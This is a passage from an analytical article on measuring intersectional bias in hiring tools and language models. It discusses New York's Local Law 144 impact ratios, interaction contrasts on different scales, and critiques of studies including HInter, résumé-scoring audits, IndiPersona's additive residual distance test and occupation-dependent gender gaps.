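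DeepSeek R1 was the only language model in the comparison to pass on both attributes separately, with lowest ratios of 0.850 by gender and 0.809 by race. Its lowest ratio for a combination was 0.620. Multiplying the separate ratios gives an expected ratio of 0.688, so the combination looks somewhat worse than its parts, but the gap is smaller than the researchers' margin of error of 0.084. The lowest of fourteen groups is also likely to look bad partly by chance. The researchers work for Eightfold.ai, whose own hiring model did best, but their warning about checking only single attributes holds regardless.

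### New York City's Local Law 144

Unlike the court in DeGraffenreid, New York City requires auditors to look at combinations. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The law only requires auditors to test for disparate impact on the race, ethnicity and sex categories in a federal workforce report, the EEO-1. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adds that auditors must calculate impact ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers must publish the ratios, but the rule sets no minimum for them.

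The department's worked example, with 2,571 applicants, shows why it asked for combinations. The lowest ratio by sex is 0.979 and the lowest by race is 0.84. Only one combination, Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below 0.80, with a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group. Selecting one more would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

The rule lets auditors leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so in the example an auditor could omit the only ratio that fails. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still publish the group's size and selection rate, from which a careful reader could work out the ratio.

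A minimum number of people would also be a better test of whether a group is too small than a percentage. In the department's other example, which has only 168 applicants, two combinations (Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men and women) contain four people each. Because four people are 2.4% of the data, the auditor must calculate these groups' ratios, even though one person's result moves a group's rate by 25 percentage points. In a pool of 100,000, the auditor could skip a group of 1,999 people because it is just under 2% of the data, although its selection rate would be accurate to about two percentage points.

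Even a complete set of ratios doesn't measure interaction. In the larger example, Black women and Asian women have almost identical ratios, 0.876 and 0.877. With White men as the baseline, the additive prediction is 41.0% for Black women and 51.0% for Asian women, but the tool selected 45.7% and 45.8%. The interaction is therefore about five points in each case, positive for Black women and negative for Asian women. The legal test is whether each group is selected nearly as often as the most selected group, which is arguably what matters most to applicants. A tester who wants to measure interactions has to calculate them separately.

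In July 2026 the EEOC (2026), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, proposed ending the EEO-1 report, which would leave New York's categories tied to a form that employers no longer file. The agency also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, and the National Law Review reports that final action is projected for November 2026. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York defines the impact ratio in its own rule, so employers there would still have to publish it.

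### Kanubala and Valera's simulation

Computer scientists have proposed many measures of "intersectional fairness", most of which compare outcomes across combined groups, as New York does. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, asked whether these measures detect interaction or only disparity.

They distinguish four types of discrimination using three quantities: the marginal effect of gender (the gap in approval rates between women and men), the marginal effect of race (the gap between Black and White applicants), and the interaction contrast, also calculated on approval rates. *Single-axis* discrimination has one marginal effect and no interaction, and *multiple* discrimination has both marginal effects and no interaction. *Intersectional* discrimination has an interaction and no marginal effects. *Compounded*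 discrimination has all three.

Kanubala and Valera then simulated five sets of 10,000 loan applicants, one without bias and one for each type. Gender and race were independent, with half of the applicants in each group. The researchers controlled the bias in the approval decision with three coefficients. The last column adds up the coefficients that apply to a Black woman:

| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender and race together | Total for a Black woman |
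|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-axis | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Multiple | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 3.08 |

Kanubala and Valera applied four common measures to each dataset. One of them, demographic disparity, is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group's approval rate to the highest group's. Among the biased datasets, the measures were lowest for single-axis bias, followed by intersectional, multiple and compounded bias in increasing order. They conclude that the measures respond more strongly to additive bias than to purely intersectional bias.

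The simulation does not establish this, because its intersectional dataset does not meet the paper's own definition of intersectional discrimination. The dataset's coefficient applies only to Black women. Suppose Black women have an approval rate of 30% and the other three groups have 50%. The average for women is then 40%, against 50% for men, and the same gap appears between Black and White applicants. An effect confined to one group creates two marginal effects of ten points and an interaction of −20 points. The paper's definitions class this combination as compounded discrimination.

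In a population split like theirs, the marginal effects are zero only if White men have the same approval rate as Black women, and White women have the same rate as Black men. The classifier that accepts only Black men and White women fits this definition. A company that hires everyone except Black women does not, although it is the standard example of the harm Crenshaw described. A better definition would require that changing either attribute alone from the baseline profile has no effect, f(1,0) = f(0,1) = f(0,0), and would cover Model B.

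The strengths of the biases are not comparable either. If the listed coefficients were the only source of bias, the gap between Black women and White men would be 2.00 in the intersectional dataset and 1.75 in the multiple one, so demographic disparity should be higher in the intersectional dataset. The reported disparity is instead higher in the multiple dataset, probably because gender and race also affect the simulated applicants' education, income, loan amount and loan duration, through coefficients that the paper does not list. The multiple dataset may have scored higher simply because it contained more bias.

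Kanubala and Valera also rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. They take the near-zero values for the unbiased dataset as evidence that the measures do not give false positives, but this rescaling gives the lowest dataset a zero whatever its original value. When they trained a classifier on each dataset and applied the measures to its predictions, some measures showed disparity in the unbiased case. They suggest that a classifier can amplify even slight bias in the data, but random variation would also produce some gap between the highest and lowest of four groups.

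Their more modest conclusion, that the measures do not separate additive from interactive bias, is correct and can be shown without simulation. If the scores of Models A and B were approval rates, demographic disparity would be 1 − 62/70 = 0.11 for both. In the simulations, all four measures rose when Kanubala and Valera strengthened the interaction coefficient, but they rose in the same way when the additive coefficients were strengthened.

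### Changing the scale

Kanubala and Valera put their coefficients inside the rule for approving a loan but define interaction in probabilities. These are different scales, and an effect that is additive on one may not be additive on the other. Suppose an employer accepts 36% of White men, 20% of White women, 20% of Black men and 10% of Black women. Whether there is an interaction depends on how one combines the separate effects:

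| Scale | Prediction for Black women | Actual rate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 + 20 − 36 = 4% | 10% | 6 points better than predicted |
| Ratios | 20 × 20 / 36 = 11.1% | 10% | 1.1 points worse than predicted |
| Log-odds | 10% | 10% | None |

The odds of acceptance are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. They are 9/16 for White men, 1/4 for White women and for Black men, and 1/9 for Black women. Being a woman multiplies the odds by 4/9 for both White and Black applicants, and being Black multiplies them by 4/9 for both men and women. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the contrast in log-odds is zero.

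This matters for AI models because many of them add up evidence internally and convert the total to a probability only at the end. Such a model may have no interaction in its internal score but still show one in its decisions, and both results are correct. Percentage points suit an applicant, who cares about the chance of getting the job, while an engineer studying how the model computes its answer may prefer log-odds. Ratios suit the four-fifths rule. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results, since it is easy afterwards to pick the one that gives the preferred answer.

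Some interactions remain under every rescaling that keeps the outputs in the same order. In Model B, changing "man" to "woman" leaves a White applicant's score unchanged and lowers a Black applicant's score. Any such rescaling keeps the first effect at zero and the second below zero, so it can't make them equal. Nor can it equalize the effects when a flip raises one group's score and lowers another's. In a single quartet, rescaling can remove an interaction only if each attribute moves the output in the same direction at both values of the other attribute, as in the employer's acceptance rates. Interactions that no rescaling can remove are stronger evidence that the model treats a combination specially.

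### Intersectionality as a theory of society

A more basic objection is that intersectionality is a theory of how institutions and history disadvantage people, and four numbers cannot capture that. Crenshaw wrote that adding Black women to "an already established analytical structure" would not solve the problem. Kanubala and Valera similarly warn that fairness audits often reduce structural or historical discrimination to gaps in outcomes, which obscures its causes.

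The General Motors layoffs illustrate these critics' concern. The company chose whom to lay off by date of hire. Changing the race or sex on an employee's record would not have altered the decision, so a flip test would have found no separate effects and no interaction. Yet every Black woman in production lost her job under the rule, because the company had hired none of them for such work before 1970. Comparing layoff rates across the four groups would have shown the harm without explaining it.

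The objection is therefore right about what a contrast of zero means, but it is much weaker against a contrast that is clearly not zero. If changing both the race and gender on a résumé, and nothing else, lowers an applicant's score by eight points when neither change alone lowers it, the model responds to that combination. An employer should want to know this, whatever theory of society explains it. Statisticians can measure an interaction without claiming to measure intersectionality, and distinguishing the two terms would avoid some of the dispute.

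Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods that separate the direct effects of race and gender from effects that pass through other variables. At General Motors, the relevant variable would have been the date of hire. Such an analysis could connect the layoffs to the earlier exclusion, but only if the analyst already suspected that the hiring dates reflected discrimination.

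## Measured responses to combinations of identities in language models

### HInter and hidden failures

Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HInter*, looked for interactions by editing existing texts. They searched film reviews and legal documents for words connected with race, gender or body type, then swapped these words one at a time and two at a time. They took the replacements from a dictionary of 116 race words, 230 gender words and 98 body words, which they had extracted from social media posts. A swap counts as a failure if the model labels the edited text differently from the original. A failure is *hidden* if the double swap changes the label but neither single swap does.

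In one example, GPT-3.5 classed a film review as negative. The reviewer mentions "people who make the world laugh" and British moviegoers. Replacing only "people" with "trans women" or only "British" with "Pakistani" left the label negative, but making both replacements changed it to positive.

Many automatic swaps produce bad English, such as "him" where the sentence needs "his". Souani and colleagues therefore compared each edited text with its original, checking every word's part of speech and its grammatical links to other words, and discarded the edits that did not match. Only 3 million of 132 million edits passed. Across 18 models, 14.61% of the double swaps that passed changed the label, and 16.62% of those failures were hidden, meaning that single swaps would have missed them. Hidden failures made up roughly one in 41 of the double swaps that passed.

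An edit can pass the grammar check and still change the meaning. In another of the hidden failures, "so funny and cute" became "so funny and manly" in a review of *The Aristocats*. "Cute" described a cartoon, not a person, so the edit changed the reviewer's opinion of the film.

The rates also depend heavily on the task. GPT-3.5 changed its label for 7% of the double-swapped film reviews, which have two possible labels, and 28% of those failures were hidden. For European Union laws, where it chose several subject labels from a list of 100, its answer changed 91% of the time, and fewer than 1% of the failures were hidden. Any added or dropped label counts as a change, so a single swap was nearly always enough to change the answer. GPT-3.5 might have changed its labels almost as often after a harmless edit, and the error rates are not adjusted for this. The models are also old. Sixteen of the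 18 are fine-tuned versions of BERT and its relatives, small text classifiers that predate today's chatbots, and the other two are GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

In a hidden failure, a model behaves like Model B, which rates the Black woman lower although neither change alone lowers the rating. But a label depends on whether the model's internal score passes a cut-off, like the employer's decision to interview. If the effects of two swaps on the score simply add, and only both together push it past the cut-off, there is an interaction in the label but not in the score.

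To check how often this happens, Rahul and colleagues applied HInter's rule to simulated questionnaire answers that contained no interaction. The rule flagged nearly every question. On real answers, its results agreed with the interaction contrast little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.059 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They reasonably add that this does not make HInter a bad tool for finding inputs on which a model fails.

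HInter can also miss an interaction. If each swap alone changes the label but both together leave it unchanged, HInter records no intersectional failure. This happens with the classifier that accepts only Black men and White women.

### Race and gender in résumé scores

A numerical score for all four profiles avoids these problems. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, drawing work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions. They gave each résumé a name that signalled race and gender, and asked GPT-3.5 to score it from 0 to 100. After adjusting for the other details on the résumé, they found these differences from White men:

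| Score relative to White men | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 |

Changing the name from White to Black lowered a man's score by 0.303 points and raised a woman's by 0.156. An and colleagues report a pooled race effect of −0.074, the average of the two, significant only at the 10% level. Testing race alone would therefore have shown only a small, uncertain penalty for Black names. Comparing White men with everyone else would have shown the others scoring 0.099 points higher on average, even though Black men scored lowest of all.

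The additive prediction for Black women is 0.223 − 0.303 = −0.080, so the interaction is +0.459. No rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove it, because changing race moves the scores for men and women in opposite directions.

Chance does not plausibly explain the interaction either. The pooled effect of −0.074 is significant only at the 10% level, so its standard error (the typical size of its random error) must be about 0.04. The pooled effect is the average of the effects of flipping race for men and women, and the interaction is the difference between those effects. With equal groups, the interaction therefore has twice the standard error, or about 0.08. The interaction is 0.459, which is more than five standard errors from zero.

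The names are a more serious concern because each of the four groups has its own set. If the Black men's names also suggested a different age or social class, the result would look like an interaction between race and gender.

The effects are small. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, it would hire about 35% of applicants. Compared with similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to be hired, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. If the groups were the same size, Black men's selection rate would be about 91% of Black women's, well above the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

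In 2025, An and colleagues published a version in *PNAS Nexus* that covers several models, including GPT-4o. Their summary in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes the same pattern of higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men.

Other audits from those years disagree about which racial groups models favour. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports racial, gender and intersectional bias in three models that ranked résumés. Webster's *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) says those models preferred White-associated names to Black-associated ones in 85% of tests, and that the bias was most extreme against Black men. But Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suggest that developers' attempts to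 correct bias after the main training may be the cause, but they did not establish this.

In Webster's own audit of eight AI platforms, several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience. A model that gives everyone much the same score will show no interaction effects but will be useless for choosing employees.

### Adding an attribute to existing questions

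In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested combinations on a much larger scale. They took single-attribute questions from existing bias tests and inserted further attributes to make 479,066 new versions. In one question, a woman who is good at science wants to major in maths, while a man wants to switch from computer science to film. A model correctly chose the woman when asked who wants to major in a technical subject. When the question described both people as Asian, the model chose the man.

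Zhang and colleagues call a change from a right answer to a wrong one *aggravation*. They call the reverse *masking*, because the added word may hide a failure on the original question. The aggravation rate is the share of previously right answers that become wrong, and the masking rate is the share of previously wrong answers that become right.

An average score can hide many answers that became right and many that became wrong. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether texts about gender were biased, adding "Black" raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.471 to 0.641, while adding "White" lowered it to 0.353. But even with "Black", 34% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

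These changes are not interactions in the sense of combined effects that differ from the sum of the separate effects. Zhang and colleagues compare only the versions of a question before and after adding the extra attribute. To measure an interaction, they would also need the question with race but without gender. A model that reacts to the word "Black" by the same amount in every question would show many cases of aggravation and masking without any interaction.

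Inserting any word, whatever its meaning, may also cause some of the changes. To check this, Zhang and colleagues inserted "standing" in the same position, in a task where five models had to choose the less biased of several options. On average, "Black" raised the F1 score by 0.102 and "White" by 0.025, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. The identity words therefore have an effect that an arbitrary adjective does not. However, the check compares average scores, in which opposite changes cancel, so it does not measure how much of the reported aggravation is noise.

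Stable answers are not always a good sign either. Qwen3-8B, one of the ten models, had an F1 score of 0.891 on the gender texts, and none of its answers changed when Zhang and colleagues added "White" or "Black". A model that labelled every text biased, regardless of its content, could produce the same result. Webster's warning about hiring platforms may also apply here.

For open-ended writing, the measured effect of combining race with gender depends on which model rates the text. Zhang and colleagues asked models to continue passages about gender and had GPT-5.2 rate the bias in each continuation. Adding "White" raised the rating for all ten models, and adding "Black" raised it for six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same continuations, with figures published for six models. Adding "White" raised its ratings for all six, but adding "Black" lowered them for all six, including four for which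 GPT-5.2's ratings had risen.

### White men without degrees

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, wrote descriptions of applicants for a loan, a job interview or a flat instead of adding attributes to existing questions. He tested every combination of gender, race, age, citizenship and education while keeping the applicants' finances or work record the same. Eighteen models rated each of the 32 profiles ten times in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

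White men without degrees had the lowest average of the eight groups defined by gender, race and education in all three settings. They were lowest or second-lowest in 46 of the 54 combinations of model and setting. Black women with degrees had the highest average in each setting, by 2.94 points for loans, 3.66 for interviews and 3.56 for flats.

Chupilkin concludes that broad racial or gender comparisons can miss this disadvantage. But his own figures show that the three separate effects predict it almost perfectly. In the loan test, women scored 0.53 points more than men, Black applicants 0.94 more than White ones, and graduates 1.54 more than non-graduates. Because every combination appears equally often, a group on the losing side of all three comparisons should fall below the overall average of 77.29 by half of each effect:

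77.29 − (0.53 + 0.94 + 1.54)/2 = 75.79.

The same calculation works for the other settings:

| White men without degrees | Additive prediction | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | 75.79 | 75.87 |
| Job interview | 92.86 | 92.71 |
| Flat | 86.73 | 86.62 |

No prediction is off by more than 0.15 points. The predicted gaps between White men without degrees and Black women with degrees are 3.01, 3.64 and 3.56 points, again very close to the actual gaps. In an additive model, the lowest-rated group is always the one with the less favoured value of every attribute, so it could have been identified in advance from the three average effects.

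The averages could still hide interactions that cancel between models or between pairs of attributes. Also, 14% of the interview ratings were already at the maximum of 100, and this ceiling can distort an additive pattern. Even so, the main finding gives no reason to suspect an interaction. It shows that models treat otherwise identical applicants differently and that the differences accumulate.

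The result also points in the opposite direction from An and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 scored Black men lowest. Chupilkin used newer models and stated each applicant's race outright, while An and colleagues signalled it with names. Either difference could explain the reversal.

### When a combination fares worse than its parts

In the loan test, White men without degrees scored lower than men as a whole, White applicants as a whole and non-graduates as a whole. Many audits would report this as intersectional bias, because they count a combination as intersectional if it scores worse than each of its attributes alone. In a November 2026 paper, Rahul and colleagues show that this criterion does not detect interactions, because a combination will usually meet it even when the attributes' effects simply add together.

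With a single score, the criterion would flag the Black woman in Model A, even though the interaction there is zero.

The problem is harder to spot when a model gives several ratings at once. Rahul and colleagues imagine a model that rates a woman three points higher than average for anxiety and a Muslim four points higher for depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is rated three points higher for anxiety and four points higher for depression. Her distance from the average is then √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is greater than the distance for either attribute alone.

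More generally, let u and v be the shifts in the ratings that belong to two attribute values, with u at least as long as v. If there is no interaction, the combination shifts the ratings by u + v. It lies farther from the average than either part whenever ‖u + v‖² > ‖u‖², which simplifies to

‖v‖² + 2u·v > 0.

When two shifts of equal length add without interaction, the combination lies farther from the average than either part if the angle between them is less than 120°. This criterion therefore depends on whether the separate effects point in similar directions, which is unrelated to interaction. In simulated data without any interaction, 75.5% of combinations met it.

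The criterion can also miss interactions. If one attribute raises anxiety and the other lowers it, their separate effects nearly cancel, so the combination may stay close to the average even when the attributes interact.

Audits often add a statistical test. The usual one shuffles the identity labels among the inputs, recalculates the differences, and checks whether the real differences are larger than the shuffled ones. Because shuffling removes the separate effects of each attribute along with any interaction between them, a significant result shows that identity matters somehow, but not that the attributes interact.

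### The additive residual distance

Rahul and colleagues propose measuring each combination's distance from its additive prediction instead. They tested this on IndiPersona, their dataset of 10,000 Indian personas. Each persona has six attributes (gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste) and appears in one of 50 everyday scenes. One is a young lesbian woman from a lower-middle-class Hindu family who is waiting for a ferry. The model is given the scene and rates its agreement with statements such as "This person is the life of the party."

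There are 82 such statements, from questionnaires on personality, enjoyment of thinking, empathy, anxiety and depression. Combining them gives nine trait scores for each persona. To predict these scores, Rahul and colleagues fit a regression that gives every attribute value its own effect and contains no interactions:

ŷ = constant + gender + age + orientation + class + religion + caste.

For each persona i, the residual yᵢ − ŷᵢ is the part of the scores that addition cannot explain. The *additive residual distance* of a subgroup is the length of its average residual:

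δ = ‖(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)‖,

where the sum runs over the n personas in the subgroup. If two attributes do not interact, the residuals of the people who share them point in random directions and their average is close to zero. The regression needs all six attributes because a subgroup that happened to contain many poor people would otherwise seem to have an interaction that was really an effect of class.

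A large distance does not show which subgroup a model treats unusually. Suppose the four profiles of Model B are equally common. An additive regression on race and gender then predicts scores that are two points too high for the Black woman and the White man, and two points too low for the White woman and the Black man. All four subgroups have a distance of two, although Model B marks down only the Black woman.

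### Testing 738 subgroups at once

Some distance will appear by chance even without an interaction, so the auditor needs to know how much. Rahul and colleagues keep each persona's additive prediction and randomly reverse the sign of its residual. If queer transgender personas all score slightly below their prediction for anxiety, about half of them will score above it after this step, and the interaction cancels out. The separate effects of being queer and being transgender remain, and the amount of random variation stays the same. Rahul and colleagues repeat the step 2,000 times to find the range of distances that chance would produce. The statisticians David Freedman and David Lane described the approach behind this comparison in 1983.

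They apply the test to every pair of attribute values shared by at least 50 personas, except pairs of caste and religion, which makes 738 subgroups. Testing each one separately at the usual 5% level would give about 37 false alarms even if the model had no interactions. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that combining more attributes produces smaller groups, and that estimates for small groups are less certain. A fixed limit on distance would therefore mostly pick out small groups.

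Rahul and colleagues account for the different sizes by converting each distance to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the subgroup's own average under random signs. For each of the 2,000 randomised datasets, they record only the largest of the 738 z-scores. To be flagged, a subgroup's z-score in the real data must exceed 95% of these maximums. The chance of one or more false alarms in the whole search should then be about 5%.

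To see whether this works, they built 150 artificial datasets from the answers of three models, keeping the separate effects and removing the interactions. They also built versions with planted interactions of known size:

| Method | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute criterion, shuffled labels | 100% | 66.1 | 48% | 6% |
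| Single-attribute criterion, separate effects kept | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32% | 99% |
| Additive residual distance, separate effects kept | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84% | 99% |

Shuffling causes the false alarms. When Rahul and colleagues replaced shuffling with random signs, even the old criterion raised almost none, but it still found only 32% of the planted interactions, while the new distance found 84%. The difference comes from the direction of the interaction. Both measures did about equally well when the combination exaggerated the separate effects of its parts. But when it changed the ratings at right angles to the sum of those effects, the old criterion found none of the smaller planted interactions, while the new distance found 53%.

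The 84% figure somewhat overstates how well the new method performs, because Rahul and colleagues planted a pattern that their own test had found in real answers. They acknowledge that this is not a fair contest. Their method is also weaker when the interaction is confined to one of the 82 questions, because measuring distance across all questions dilutes it. It found 53% of such interactions, while a separate regression for each question, with standard errors that allow for unequal noise, found 97%. However, only about half of the interactions flagged by the regressions were real.

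### Interactions in IndiPersona

Rahul and colleagues then tested the real answers of 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters. On the nine trait scores, their method flagged an average of 3.0% of the subgroups, or 22 out of 738. The older single-attribute criterion, with shuffled labels, flagged 7.1%, or 52. Only about nine subgroups appeared on both lists, so the older criterion mostly found different subgroups, which being less strict would not explain by itself. A fourteenth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had 11 flagged subgroups.

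The strongest interactions involve gender identity and sexual orientation. These pairs make up less than 2% of the subgroups but account for a third of the flags. Queer transgender people and heterosexual transgender people stood out in all 13 models. Most models rated queer transgender personas as more outgoing and less anxious than the two labels predicted.

However, an interaction in one subgroup leaves residuals in neighbouring subgroups, as in Model B, so the flags are not separate findings. Queer men were also flagged in 12 models, but remained significant in only four when Rahul and colleagues allowed for the interaction among queer transgender people.

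Some flags may reflect confusing descriptions rather than bias. Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently, so IndiPersona includes men described as lesbian and children with a stated sexual orientation. The combination of "man" and "lesbian" was significant in 11 models when the test used all the separate questions, but strange answers to a contradictory description are unsurprising.

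To confirm that the labels themselves caused the interactions, Rahul and colleagues built quartets, each containing a persona and three copies that differed only in the first label, the second label, or both. As a reference, they used two small changes they did not expect to interact, from adult to senior citizen and from middle class to upper middle class.

| Labels changed | Median size of interaction | Models that exceeded the reference |
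|---|---|---|
| Man → transgender person, heterosexual → queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man → woman, heterosexual → queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
| Brahmin → Dalit, rich → poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult → senior citizen, middle → upper middle class (reference) | 0.47 | |

The caste result is the most useful for anyone planning an audit, because the main test had missed it. IndiPersona has 31 caste and community labels and six classes, so 10,000 personas average only about 54 per combination. Rahul and colleagues did not test the 47 combinations with fewer than 50 personas. Quartets don't require many personas that share two labels, because the tester writes each version deliberately, but the tester has to suspect a combination before testing it.

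### Rounded answers and third attributes

The test works less well on questionnaire answers. Models rate each statement in whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction just as HInter's labels do. Rahul and colleagues give the example of an underlying rating of 2.2 to which two attributes each add 0.2. Either attribute alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3.

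In simulated data with rounded answers and no planted interaction, the study's method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets, compared with its 5% target. That figure excludes subgroups where rounding alone should produce a detectable interaction. If those count as false alarms, as the study's pre-registered plan required, the rate is 40%. The published alternatives tested in the study raised false alarms in at least 73% of datasets, even excluding those subgroups.

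The audit also covers only pairs of attributes. A pair can stand out because of a third attribute that the test leaves out. When Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction among three attributes, it showed up in the three pairs of those attributes, but only if it was large. A weak rule against one combination of three attributes could go unnoticed.

### Surviving interactions and harm

Rahul and colleagues repeated the audit for five of the models with 5,000 new personas. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were significant again. Some of the others probably had real effects that were too weak to detect in a sample half the size. The two transgender subgroups were significant again in all five models, so the main finding is much better supported than the full list of flagged subgroups.

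The direction of the interaction is less certain. Among 12 models tested with three wordings, seven rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than predicted under the original wording. Five did so under one rewording and one under the other. At least two of the four main combinations of gender identity and orientation still interacted in ten models under one rewording and in eight under the other. So it is fairly safe to say that these labels interact, but not that combining them makes a model's description of someone more or less favourable.

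A reliable interaction does not necessarily harm anyone. Under the original wording, a typical model gave queer transgender personas anxiety ratings 0.28 points lower than predicted, on a scale from 0 to 21. A larger difference of this kind could delay treatment if a clinic used the ratings to decide whom to screen for anxiety, but it could save people money if an insurer used them to set prices. Rahul and colleagues measured how models describe people and did not study the effects of those descriptions.

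In An and colleagues' résumé test, the interaction benefits Black women, who score higher than the separate effects of race and gender predict. Black men are disadvantaged, which a test can detect by changing only the race on a White man's résumé. In Chupilkin's study, White men without degrees score about three points lower than the best-rated group in each setting, with almost no interaction. An audit that reported only interaction effects would miss this gap.

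## Reliance that appears only in certain contexts

A model can also react to a single attribute differently depending on the rest of the input. It might score men and women equally for office jobs but score women lower for engineering jobs. The job is not one of the attributes an invariance test flips, because the score should depend on it, but flipping gender should not change the score for any job.

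Let D(c) be the average flip effect of an attribute in context c. For two contexts, the interaction is

D(c₂) − D(c₁) = [f(1, c₂) − f(0, c₂)] − [f(1, c₁) − f(0, c₁)],

where f(0, c) and f(1, c) are the average outputs before and after the flip. This is the usual interaction contrast, with a feature of the context in place of the second attribute. *Context-dependent reliance* of this kind takes three forms, shown here for a flip from "man" to "woman":

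| Effect of the flip (invented numbers) | Office job | Engineering job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in one context | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Opposite in sign | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Different in size | −2 | −6 | −4 |

A tester who tries only office jobs will miss the first effect, get the direction of the second wrong and underestimate the third. Mixing the two jobs reveals the first and third, but the second has opposite signs in the two jobs and cancels in a signed average. It is safest to report D(c) separately for each context.

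The chain argument cannot rule out reliance that appears only in other contexts, because it covers every profile within a single context. A tester can list the 1,024 profiles that ten two-valued attributes produce, but not every job advert, instruction and company description that a hiring model might receive.

### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 2026) is the clearest example of effects that cancel. The researchers had six language models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with a randomly assigned gender in each prompt (Bot Mutiny, *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening*, 2026). Models then scored the candidates and suggested salaries. The six included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B (Antipov, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам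 в ИТ*, 2026).

Women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where they hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, the gap was close to zero. In a simulated first round of selection, the 2.7% gap made women in the most male-dominated occupations 4.8 percentage points less likely to get through.

Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School who was not speaking for the study, said in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier audits contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the disagreement, since audits of different jobs would find different gaps. His other claim, that an AI can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation, goes a little too far. If women lose at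 one end of the range and gain at the other, gender probably makes little difference in some occupations in between.

He recommends auditing each occupation separately, which is right in principle but leaves little data for each one. The study's 35,280 résumés average only 60 per occupation and model. Testing 98 occupations at the usual 5% level would also produce about five false alarms per model even if gender had no effect. Grouping occupations by their share of women avoids much of this problem, but the tester has to guess in advance that the share of women is what matters.

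Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) found a similar pattern with real adverts. They gave several mid-sized open models 332,044 job postings and asked whether an equally qualified man or woman should get a callback. Women had lower callback rates in male-dominated occupations and higher rates in female-associated ones. These effects did not cancel out, and most models favoured men overall, especially for better-paid jobs.

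In the *Automating inequality?* experiments, the gender gap in salary advice varied with occupation. Antipov reports that when the prompt stated the candidate's gender, models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps between men and women. When the researchers used names instead of stated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, but GPT-5.4 recommended more.

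The study also shows why testing only the screening model may not be enough. An ordinary flip, which changes the stated gender on a finished résumé, could change the résumé's score. But the models had already written different résumés for men and women. Women's résumés more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. Even with names, pronouns and other direct references to gender removed, a classifier could identify the intended gender 81% of the time. The flip leaves those differences in place, so it measures only part of what happens to a woman who uses AI to write her résumé.

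Instructions did not fix the problem. According to Carrasco Farré, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed little, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%. Even a gentler version of the second instruction would fail if it raised women's scores equally in every occupation, because a uniform correction cannot remove an interaction. Adding 2.7%, for example, would close the gap in male-dominated jobs but double women's advantage in female-dominated ones.

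Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* covers racial bias in hiring tools, which can disappear in the same way when selection figures for different jobs are pooled. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. A tool selects 30 White and 20 Black applicants for the first job, and 20 White and 30 Black applicants for the second. The impact ratio is 0.67 for each job but 1.00 for the two together. Because selection records measure only outcomes, a gap for one job does not prove that the tool would have decided differently had an applicant's race been different.

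### Company details in the prompt

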